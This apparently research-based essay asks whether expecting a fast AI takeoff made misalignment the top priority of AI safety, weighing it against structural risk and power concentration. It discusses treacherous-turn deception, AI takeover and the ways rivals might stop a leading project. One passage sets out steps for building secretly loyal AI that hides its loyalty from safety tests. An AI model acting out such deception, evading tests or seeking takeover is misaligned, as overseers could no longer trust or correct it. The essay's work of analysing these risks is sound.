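# Did belief in a fast AI takeoff make misalignment the first priority of AI safety?

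## What do fast takeoff, decisive advantage and structural risk mean?

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause very large-scale harm and how people might prevent it. The field took shape in the early 2000s around a handful of researchers and philosophers. For about two decades, researchers in the field spent most of their effort on the risk that a very capable machine might pursue goals its makers did not intend. They gave much less attention to competition between the companies and states building such machines, the institutions that might restrain them, and who would control the winning system.

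Early AI safety researchers put machines' goals first, whereas debate over nuclear weapons has centred on governments and arms races. One possible explanation is that these researchers expected AI to advance very quickly. If a single AI system could go from modest ability to overwhelming power in a few days, nobody else would have time to react. That system's goals would then determine the future, so getting them right would be nearly the whole task.

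### Two ways to measure a takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence on the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate much of its vocabulary, sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the RAND Corporation, that Bostrom measures this time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds human performance in virtually every domain.

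A *fast takeoff* here means one too quick for rivals or institutions to respond, since the question of priorities depends on whether anyone can act in time. It can last longer than a few days. Sarma and colleagues describe a "rapid" position in which AI research automates itself and compresses years of progress into months or weeks, which they classify as "fast" or "moderate" in Bostrom's terms. When a writer predicts a fast takeoff, the time scale they give is more informative than the word "fast".

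In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different measure, which calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. Even a slow takeoff would therefore include four years of growth averaging about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent today. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched historical estimates of world output for any doubling that came without an earlier doubling over at most four times as many years. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and the records for the older one are sparse. The Industrial Revolution is not one of them, so it was also slow by this standard.

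*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the measure with a simple model. It supposes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the economy first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore very nearly doubled over those four years, and a little ordinary human growth would complete the doubling. The takeoff counts as slow even though AI output went from about 1 percent of human output to three times human output in five years.

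Tripling each year is roughly the borderline between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI output was half of human output. Total output would have grown by only about 50 percent in the preceding four years, so the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's measure.

The two measures can give opposite results. Sarma and colleagues point out that capabilities might leap ahead inside a laboratory before anyone deploys the result. By Bostrom's measure, that is a fast takeoff, but world output would hardly change at first, and outsiders would see little until the laboratory decided to release something. Conversely, modest improvements that businesses adopt very quickly could transform the economy without a dramatic jump in what the best system can do.

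### Speed, continuity and locality

A fast takeoff need not be sudden or confined to one project, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating "fast" as if it meant all three. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes them. Speed is how much time the takeoff takes. A *discontinuity* is a jump in capability far above the earlier trend. Locality (Carlsmith's word is "concentrated") is whether one actor ends up with much more powerful AI than anyone else or the whole field advances together. Carlsmith also separates these properties from their possible causes, such as an AI system that repeatedly improves itself. A takeoff might be fast even without such a feedback loop. If the world already has far more computing hardware than a newly discovered algorithm needs, capability can climb quickly.

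In a *continuous takeoff*, slightly weaker systems come before each powerful one, so there is no sudden jump, but progress can still be quick. Tom Davidson's model for the funder Open Philanthropy estimates how long the world would need to get from AI that can perform 20 percent of tasks to AI that can perform all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second kind of system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as the first. The model's median estimate is about three years, without requiring a sudden jump. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

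For years, though, people on both sides called this picture "slow takeoff". The LessWrong writer Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, complained that the label had led people to talk past one another. Raemon guessed that smooth takeoffs would on average take less calendar time, because AI would speed up AI research throughout and not only at the end. The complaint about wording is fair whether or not that guess is right, because a researcher who moved from "fast" to "slow" takeoff may have stopped expecting a sudden jump but still expected AI to advance faster than any government could respond.

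Google DeepMind's plans allow for AI progress that is continuous but could still be fast. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not leap if inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. They do not rely on any limit to progress per calendar year, because automated research might accelerate itself and leave very little time to notice problems and react.

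Locality bears most directly on who ends up in charge, and neither of the other two properties determines whether a takeoff is local. Several laboratories could advance rapidly within weeks of each other, and a continuous takeoff could leave one of them far ahead. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, summarises the argument that if progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

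### One winner or many

Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chooses. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly, as having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by the opponents. A laboratory would qualify if its AI could disable every other country's weapons and communications, and could not itself be stopped. This standard is hard to meet, and commenters on Grace's guide disagreed about whether the United States met it just after 1945, when no other country had atomic bombs. One thought that a sufficiently ruthless attack on Soviet cities might have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a huge stretch of territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942.

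Grace notes that copies of one AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity and still not have a decisive advantage, because different owners might control different copies. She adds that technologies usually spread this way.

The holder of a decisive advantage could create a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. Examples would be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that no one could threaten or thwart. Bostrom left open whether a singleton would be good or bad, but thought one was more likely than not to form eventually. A singleton could form through conquest, but states might also build one by agreement.

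The alternative is a *multipolar scenario*, which AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines as one "where no single AI or agent takes over the world". For example, a dozen states and companies might each run AI systems of similar strength, with none able to dictate to the others. This may not be safer than a singleton. Carlsmith draws a comparison with chimpanzees, which have no say in the Earth's future even though no single human being or institution rules it. Many AI systems could together leave people without a say, either by seizing power or through *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state.

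### What could go wrong, and whose fault it would be

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Shah and colleagues use a somewhat narrower definition, in which the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Their example is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checks, even though it has information showing they are false.

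*Power concentration* is a different danger, in which a small group of people uses AI to gain or keep control over everyone else. Bostrom described it in 2005, with a state, an elite group or an individual using a decisive technological lead to harm the rest of humanity or to take enormous resources. The AI doesn't have to be disobedient for this to happen, and an obedient one would serve the group better. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that AI which reliably does what people ask creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. The paper also treats misalignment as a catastrophic risk, so it presents a trade-off between the two.

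Power concentration is also hard to place in the standard lists of risks. In Shah and colleagues' paper, the misuse entry covers a user who acts against the developer's wishes, so it would exclude a developer who used its own system against the public. The paper says its list is not exhaustive.

*Structural risk* is danger that comes from incentives and competition among many actors rather than from one actor's intent or one system's fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the term in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because analysts had been dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, and some of the worst possibilities were neither. In one of their examples, AI becomes good enough at analysing sensor data to find submarines that could once hide. A state that fears losing its nuclear missiles then has a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself and every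 AI system involved works as designed. Their historical parallel is the European railway network in 1914, whose interlocking timetables, on one prominent but still contested reading, forced all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise and so helped to bring on the war.

Misalignment and structural risk can occur in the same event. For example, a company's tests might show that its newest AI agent sometimes tries to gain access nobody gave it, just as a rival is about to release something comparable. The company might train away the behaviour it can see and ship the product, only for the agent to do the same thing months later where no one is watching. This would be misalignment, because the agent's goals caused the damage. It would also be structural risk, because a more scrupulous chief executive at that one company would have changed little if the rival was going to ship anyway. Carlsmith expects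 something like this at scale, with less cautious competitors pushing cautious developers towards deployment even when those developers know that their most capable agents are prone to seek power.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount a small, real case in which incentives contributed to an AI accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

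Because of overlaps like this, the subject of a researcher's papers is imperfect evidence of what that researcher feared. Someone who spends a career studying the goals of AI systems may think competition is the main reason those goals will go wrong. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, and concludes that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural.

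### The order of priorities and its possible causes

The ranking to be explained is the *misalignment-first priority*, the judgement that work on AI systems' goals should come before work on competition, institutions or who holds power. People could hold this view without thinking the other problems trivial. In a 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe described the two kinds of work as sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements, since managing competition better can reduce the technical burden and progress on safety can ease competition.

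Belief in a fast takeoff is the proposed explanation, and at least some of the early debate did depend on takeoff speed. Grace observed in 2014 that few people expected a single AI project to dictate the future, and that those who rejected the idea often did so because they doubted an earlier step, such as one project overtaking the whole world in under a month. Carlsmith later wrote that he had met people who assumed misaligned AI could threaten humanity only if takeoff were fast, sudden, concentrated or self-reinforcing. He suspected that the emphasis of the earlier literature had led them to assume this.

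Something other than belief in a fast takeoff could explain why misalignment came first. In 2025, Shah and colleagues assumed continuous progress but still set structural risks aside, because such risks often need new norms or institutions and are much harder for an AI developer to address. That reason depends on who is doing the work and would hold at any takeoff speed, although their paper is a poor test because it also allows for a very fast takeoff. The main rival explanation is also about who was doing the work. The field's founders were drawn to puzzles about machine minds, and they might have started with machines' goals whatever they believed about takeoff. If belief in a fast takeoff made misalignment the first priority, researchers who gave up that belief should have reordered their concerns, whereas if the founders' interests did, the order should have changed mainly when different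 people joined the field.

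## How does a fast takeoff argue for putting misalignment first?

The argument starts from a forecast about speed and ends with a conclusion about where people should put their effort. In full, it has six steps:

1. One project's AI becomes more capable much faster than its rivals can follow.
2. That lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The AI itself, and not its developers, ends up holding the advantage.
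4. The AI's goals are stable and settle what happens afterwards.
5. So market structure, institutions and the spread of power beforehand make little difference.
6. So effort should go first to the AI's goals.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reconstructs the best-known case for existential risk from AI much like the first four steps. It holds that self-improvement quickly makes one project dominant, and that the superintelligence this project has built may well have goals that are disastrous for people. The last two steps derive a ranking of problems from that warning.

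### How a short lag becomes a large lead

Imagine two projects on the same path, with the second a fixed time L behind the first. If capability doubles in every period d, the first project is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d), which is one doubling for each d that fits into the lag. A lag of six months gives very different leads at different speeds:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
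| year | 1.4 times |
| month | 64 times |
| week | about 67 million times |

A six-month lead is ordinary. According to Grace's reading guide to Bostrom, leading projects in some historical cases were a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If growth is fast enough, the leader therefore doesn't need an unusually large head start.

The formula makes several assumptions that favour the argument. It holds the lag constant and rules out copying, so the follower learns nothing from the leader's published work, departing staff or stolen files. It also assumes that capability converts directly into power, so that 64 times the research ability brings 64 times the influence over armies and factories. Finally, it assumes that growth lasts as long as the lag. If capability doubled weekly for ten weeks and then levelled off, the leader would become at most about 1,000 times as capable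 as the follower, and the lead would disappear once the follower reached the same plateau.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) mentions that a small initial American lead might compound into a much larger one. This could happen if the leader's AI were already doing AI research while the follower still relied on people.

### Would capability grow that fast?

Doubling times of weeks would probably require AI that improves itself. In Bostrom's account, the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of the next gain. Once AI does the design work, each gain adds to the effort that goes into the next one. In Bostrom's illustrative model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches 1,000 times its starting level just before the end of month 18, and goes to infinity at the end of that month.

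No real quantity becomes infinite, but on a curve of this shape even a short lag becomes a wide gap in capability. In the simplest version, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before the endpoint. Suppose a rival is 30 days behind. When the leader is one day from the endpoint, the rival is 31 days from it, so the leader is 31 times as capable. When the leader is one hour away, it is 721 times as capable.

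Thorstad doubts that growth could continue like this, mainly because good ideas become harder to find. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, the United States approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved steadily between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold, and companies kept up the pace by spending far more money and hiring far more staff. This undercuts Bostrom's model, which assumes that roughly constant effort produced the steady doubling of computer performance.

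Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but not the rest, the whole would run only ten times as fast. New chip factories and power plants also take time to build, however clever their designers are. Thorstad adds that rapid growth often fades. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

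These are good reasons to doubt growth through many orders of magnitude, the claim Thorstad attacks, but a dangerous lead might need much less. Ten doublings within the lag would put the leader about 1,000 times ahead, and diminishing returns build up less over ten doublings than over forty. *Rebooting the singularity* (Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, 2025) replies to Thorstad partly along these lines. It argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for safety. It also presents evidence that strong growth is plausible.

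Their model assumes that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a company staffed by copies of one engineer would share all of that engineer's blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company hiring more people has to take weaker and weaker candidates. The critic accepted that a few copies would add output roughly in proportion, so they mainly disagree about how much another copy adds when a laboratory already has many.

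Even very fast growth would not put one project far ahead if all projects grew at a similar pace. Grace pointed out that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace. Her guide also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who said that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable system architectures make a huge difference.

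The recent competition between the United States and China is a similar case. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) estimates that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure, and reports private AI investment in 2024 of $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. These advantages had not produced a lasting gap in capability. A believer in fast takeoff could answer that people still did most AI research in those years, before the feedback loop would have begun.

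### From a lead to dominance

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a recent statement of the second step by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion, it is plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. This does not explain how a superhuman system would use its abilities to take control of the world.

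Christiano estimated in a contribution to Grace's 2014 guide that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that would make the team equivalent to only $10 trillion of ordinary spending, a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. If everyone else followed the same path six months behind, the team's capability would have to double about every two weeks for the whole six months to give it a 10,000-fold lead.

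Christiano thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. He also expected a small group to gain more by selling or leasing an invention than by keeping it to itself. Grace made the same point using the invention of writing as an example. Writing must have looked like a way to speed up all further invention, but its inventor would probably still have been wrong to hoard it to try to take power alone.

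One commenter, diegocaleiro, objected to Christiano that a project would not need half of the world economy if it could control a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It might also steal wealth faster than the rest of the world created it. Christiano replied that the project would then have to be better at theft than everyone else combined. He thought it much more likely that an economically dominant firm would have its assets confiscated by force, since AI looked better suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in personnel and equipment. The commenter answered with the example of the Italian mafia, which runs legitimate businesses, controls part of the police and breaks up coordination among the rest.

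Their disagreement was mainly about the first step, the sudden jump in capability, and much less about whether such a jump would lead to dominance. Christiano accepted that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. He also described another route to such an advantage. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity on Earth, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up holding 90 percent of them by value.

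Other readers of the guide discussed Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Critics replied that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, thought the allies made the conquests a better analogy, because an AI might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge. If so, comparing the project's output with the world's would overstate what the project needs, because it could use other people's armies.

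Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether there is any threshold at which AI suddenly confers dominance. A system at capability level 30 might overwhelm rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. The leader therefore has to get far ahead and stay there, and its rivals have several ways to stop it. They can train their own systems on the leader's outputs or steal its model. AI companies were generally thought to reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding top-priority operations by well-resourced states. A desperate government could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

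All of these responses take time, so they work best against a lead that builds up over years. If a state learns of an intelligence explosion only after it has finished, bombing will no longer help. However, a spy already inside the laboratory could steal the model during the explosion, though the thief would still need enough hardware and skill to run and improve it.

Far superior power has often failed to bring control. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, as well as North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently repelled attempts at contact. But outsiders have failed there partly because they have little to gain and are unwilling to kill everyone on the island. Mateusz is discussing whether a government could impose its values without doing unacceptable moral harm,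 and he allows that an AI might take over or greatly destabilise civilisation even if no government could use it to impose its values. An AI that placed no value on human lives would not share the outsiders' unwillingness to kill, so dominance may be easier for a misaligned AI than for the state that built it.

### One dominant system or several

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether one AI or many would shape the future. They model two power-seeking AI systems, one of which starts later than the other. The first system tries to disable its rival permanently before the rival can prepare a defence. It succeeds if preparing its attack takes less time than the delay before its rival starts plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. If the rival starts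 15 days later, its defence is ready on day 25 and both systems survive. If it starts 25 days later, its defence would not be ready until day 35, so the first system wins.

The length of the takeoff delays both systems equally, so it cancels out of this condition. Speed can still affect whether there is a single winner by changing the other quantities. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that both attack and defence take less time if the systems are very advanced when they emerge. If the preparation times in the example fell tenfold, to 3 days and 1 day, the first system would win easily with the same 15-day lag. The outcome depends mainly on how the lag compares with the time needed to attack. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set the average lag at 60 units of time, the attack time at 6 and the defence time at 3, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and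 a defence time of 3, the probability of a single winner is about 0.3 percent.

The more competitors there are, the less likely any one of them is to gain a decisive advantage. The first system has to beat every rival's defence and divide its resources among several attacks. If it is also unsure whether it is first, attacking becomes riskier, because it would have no defence if another system struck. Having more projects also tends to shorten the lag between any two of them.

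### Why the AI would hold the advantage

If the winning system obeyed its developers, they would hold the advantage and the main danger would be power concentration. The third step is easiest to defend as a modest claim, without a prediction that the AI will rebel. Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* considers an AI that could take over the world if it tried. Once an AI has that ability, whether it takes over depends on how it makes choices. Its developers may still give the orders, but only because its goals lead it to obey them.

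A fast takeoff makes it more likely that this situation will arise before anyone has checked those goals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion would raise the risk of losing control of AI, because development would be rapid and less cautious. They offer this as a reason to doubt that any country would win dominance by racing, but it also supports the third step of the argument about priorities, since the speed that creates the lead also makes it harder for people to keep.

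The same assumption rules out the usual way of making a technology safe, which is to build it, see how it fails and fix it. Adamczewski, working at the Future of Humanity Institute, traces three of the claims in *Superintelligence* to the assumption of a discontinuous jump: that a single system could gain a decisive advantage, that people could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that a *treacherous turn* is likely. Bostrom uses that term for a scenario in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because its developers would otherwise correct it or shut it down, and then pursues its real goals once nobody can stop it.

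To carry out a treacherous turn, an AI has to understand that it should hide its goals and be able to hide them well. If capability rises gradually, some earlier systems should be able to plan such a deception but be too clumsy to pull it off, and developers would catch them. A sudden jump could skip that stage. The first system to attempt deception might already be good at it, and its record of good behaviour would then be very weak evidence about its goals. In a quick but continuous takeoff, the clumsy systems would exist, but developers might have only weeks to learn from them.

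But people might see a fault early and still fail to fix it, as commenters on LessWrong argued in reply to a summary of Adamczewski's work. A misaligned system might behave well enough to be useful, so companies would keep selling it. One commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents while some countries banned the research and others accelerated it, and was confident only that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough. If they are right, misalignment remains dangerous in a slow takeoff partly because institutions respond badly, which makes work on institutions more valuable.

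Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get difficult things right on the first attempt, as with the Moon landing, by practising where the stakes are lower. With AI, such practice may mislead, because a system that cannot yet take over has a reason to behave well that disappears once it can. Developers could still learn from catching failed takeover attempts. Carlsmith also thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever in a position to take over, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. On that view, policy might prevent an AI from gaining a decisive advantage.

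### Do the AI's goals settle everything?

The fourth step assumes that the winning AI would use its advantage and keep its goals afterwards. People usually expect it to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that this reasoning shows the AI would destroy humanity. States seek power too, but they do not destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. They also cite work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow showing that some of the traditional arguments may fail in standard decision theory if we know nothing about an AI's goals.

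This objection is a reason to think catastrophe less likely, but whether the AI spares people still depends on whether its goals include valuing them. An AI whose goals drifted as it rewrote itself would be a bigger problem for the argument, because the values its designers gave it might not last. Early writers on LessWrong knew this and worked on how goals could survive self-modification. Someone replying to Adamczewski's summary observed that this problem has nothing to do with sudden growth.

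### Where structural risk drops out

The fifth step is the reason for setting competition and institutions aside, and it applies whether the AI's goals turn out good or bad. A system that can defeat every army can also ignore every treaty, regulator and court if its goals are bad. If its goals are good, it could solve the problems people had left unsolved. Grace's summary of Bostrom describes a singleton as an agency "strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems", which include arms races and ruinous competition. Either way, a society would seem to have gained little from spending the previous decade improving its institutions.

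Even if institutions become powerless once a dominant AI exists, it doesn't follow that they mattered little beforehand. They would already have influenced which project built it, how long that project spent on testing, and whether anyone could have ordered a halt. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project has a 50 percent chance of getting its AI's goals right with two years for testing, and a 20 percent chance with two months. Even if the takeoff itself lasted only a day, an agreement that secured the two years would raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points, as much as a technical breakthrough that raised the two-month project's chance to 50 percent.

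Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how competition shortens that time. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of capability before a stronger system replaces it. Fierce competition also draws people and computing power away from safety work. An AI's goals therefore depend partly on the conditions in which its developers work.

Belief in a decisive advantage can create those conditions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this with a simple game between two countries, in which the numbers only rank the outcomes. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, and if both race, each gets 2. Whatever the other does, each country does better by racing, although both would be better off if both held back. The 4 is the payoff from world dominance. When they lower it to 3, because a lead may not bring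 dominance, a country whose rival holds back gains nothing by racing. Expecting a decisive advantage also gives a country that is falling behind a reason to attack first. So belief in the second step, which is supposed to make structural risk unimportant, is also one of the main sources of that risk.

A defender of putting misalignment first can accept all this and still argue that somebody has to know how to give an AI good goals. Extra time is worth little if nobody uses it to learn how, and even a careful project may fail if the technical problem is unsolved. This is a strong reply, but it supports less than the sixth step claims. It shows that misalignment could be the most important danger. It doesn't show whether the next person or million dollars should go to technical research or to slowing a race. That depends on what each would achieve, which we can't work out from a forecast of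 takeoff speed.

A fast takeoff makes early technical research more necessary but also harder. Researchers could not wait to examine the dangerous system, so they would have to prepare using weaker systems or theory. Thorstad warns that such preparation can become outdated if AI is still a long way off, just as safety methods designed for the logic-based programs of earlier decades would have become outdated once deep learning replaced those programs.

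Someone could accept the argument and still think a fast takeoff unlikely. One person who replied to Adamczewski's summary suggested that many people moved by these arguments put the chance of a discontinuity below 50 percent, perhaps far below, and still thought it worth preparing for. If that chance fell from 40 percent to 20 percent, they might not change what they worked on. Others could reject the first step completely and still put misalignment first. Carlsmith describes a world in which no single AI can take over but many could by acting together, and in which people rely on some AI systems to restrain the rest. The goals of those systems would matter a great deal even if that world came about slowly.

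## Why not worry first about the people who control the leading AI?

Someone who expected a fast takeoff, and expected the developers to keep control of the winning AI, would worry most about power concentration. Expecting a fast takeoff is a reason to put misalignment first only if one also believes that the developers will probably lose control or that they would do little harm if they kept it.

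A rough comparison of the two dangers can start by assuming that one project is certain to gain a decisive advantage. Let p be the chance that its developers fail to control the AI, and q the chance that they abuse their power if they succeed. If both outcomes are equally bad, misalignment is the larger danger when p is greater than (1 − p) × q. With q at 50 percent, p has to exceed one third. If p is only 10 percent, the developers are the larger danger, because the chance of abuse is then 45 percent. But if abuse would be only a tenth as bad as losing control to the AI, misalignment is again the larger danger. Takeoff speed isn't part of this comparison, although a fast takeoff could raise p by leaving less time for testing.

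### Who expects control to fail?

Bostrom stated this belief in *Superintelligence*. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the book describes two control problems. The sponsors of the first project have to make sure that the engineers they hire act in the sponsors' interests, which may be difficult but is not unusual. People also have to make sure that the AI acts in their interests, which Bostrom considered exceptionally difficult. Neither problem is about whether the sponsors' interests are good for everyone else, though Bostrom had already warned in *Existential Risks* (2002) that a small group in control of the first superintelligence could form a repressive world government.

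Recent writers disagree more about who, if anyone, will control superintelligence than about how fast AI will advance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts expert opinion into three camps, two of which differ on this question. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The "extinction doctrine" holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out or lose its power permanently. The paper treats Aschenbrenner and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to study AI risk systematically, as fairly clear examples of the dominance and extinction camps, respectively.

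These two camps largely agree about how quickly AI will improve and how powerful it will become. They also agree that nobody could control a superintelligence built before researchers had solved the alignment problem. Their priorities differ mainly because the dominance camp expects researchers to solve that problem in time and the extinction camp doesn't.

The third camp holds the "replacement doctrine", which predicts that AI will do much of the work people do now without giving one actor control of the world or ending civilisation. A government that believed this would compete in AI for ordinary economic reasons. A government that believed the dominance doctrine might take extreme measures to stop other countries from developing advanced AI, and the first government would see those measures as needless provocation. A government that believed the extinction doctrine would think a race gives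 developers a reason to neglect safety, whoever is winning.

Many leaders of AI companies share the dominance camp's optimism about control. A company that expected to lose control of its product would struggle to justify building it, so this optimism may come partly from the company's position as well as from the evidence. The categories are also loose. The paper associates Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with the replacement doctrine because of an essay on AI's benefits, but it also reports that he expects dramatic progress within a few years and puts the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10 to 25 percent.

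The paper's four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture. The paper has no separate category for people who expect someone to achieve dominance and fear whoever does. It mentions that danger as a complication for the dominance doctrine, since a country that won the race might then suffer a coup by whoever controlled its AI.

People who want their own country to win usually rely on the belief that the winners would act well. Mateusz calls one version of this belief the "beneficial US hegemony thesis", that it would be good for the United States to gain a decisive advantage first. Advocates of racing usually assume this without arguing for it. Mateusz warns that victory could give power to a small ruling class, made up of the government and its allied developers, and erode the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

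Someone can also distrust the winners and still think that lasting tyranny is unlikely. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin rates permanent worldwide totalitarianism as moderate to high in severity but low in plausibility, because totalitarian states are rare and a modest increase in authoritarianism seems more likely. Martin acknowledges that these ratings are first impressions. The rarity of totalitarian states is also weak evidence if AI removes some of the obstacles that have kept them rare.

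### How a few people could stage a coup

One such obstacle is that nobody can seize or hold a country alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Coup attempts are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI could do all these jobs, a leader would no longer need these people to cooperate.

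The simplest route is for AI systems to be openly loyal to one person. A head of state often formally commands the armed forces and could use that authority to demand that military AI follow their orders. Commanders might object that such a system could obey an illegal order, but they might also be reluctant to let a machine decide which orders are legal. In a war, or when a rival seemed about to deploy similar weapons, they might accept the system before settling that question.

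AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The report describes how the head of an AI company could introduce them:

1. The chief executive replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that follow the chief executive's orders.
2. The chief executive orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, so that it appears to serve its users while working for the chief executive.
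3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor and helps to hide it from safety tests.
4. The armed forces buy weapons and communications systems that these AI systems designed. Outside auditors, who have weaker AI, find nothing wrong.
5. The chief executive gives an order, and the military systems seize power.

A third possibility is that a few people have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's. They could use it to hack into the army's autonomous weapons, or to design their own weapons and build them in automated factories. Building their own weapons would work even if the army had no AI. The plotters might not need to match the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

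A coup in the country with the best AI could lead to control of the world. The new rulers might stop other countries from developing powerful AI, build weapons that changed the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did, or make their economy outgrow all others.

The report assumes that AI will surpass top human experts in the skills needed to seize power. It estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. It gets this range by dividing the company's expected computing power, about 10²³ operations per second, by estimates of the brain's, which go from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

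The takeoff assumption is less strict. Davidson, who had earlier modelled takeoff speeds, gives a 40 percent chance that better software alone will bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. Progress would then be nine times as fast as before, and a four-month lead would be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

Progress this fast would make exclusive access more likely, but a project could also get far ahead with slower progress. Rising costs might drive out competitors, or a government might merge all the leading projects into one and keep its lead for years. AI could be made openly loyal to a head of state without any project having a lead, as long as the army and government used AI widely. Davidson and colleagues therefore think the risk would be serious even with several equally capable companies, though much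 higher with only one. They acknowledge evidence against concentration, such as that the number of groups training models close to the best grew from four before 2020 to more than twenty afterwards, but they think the evidence for concentration is stronger overall.

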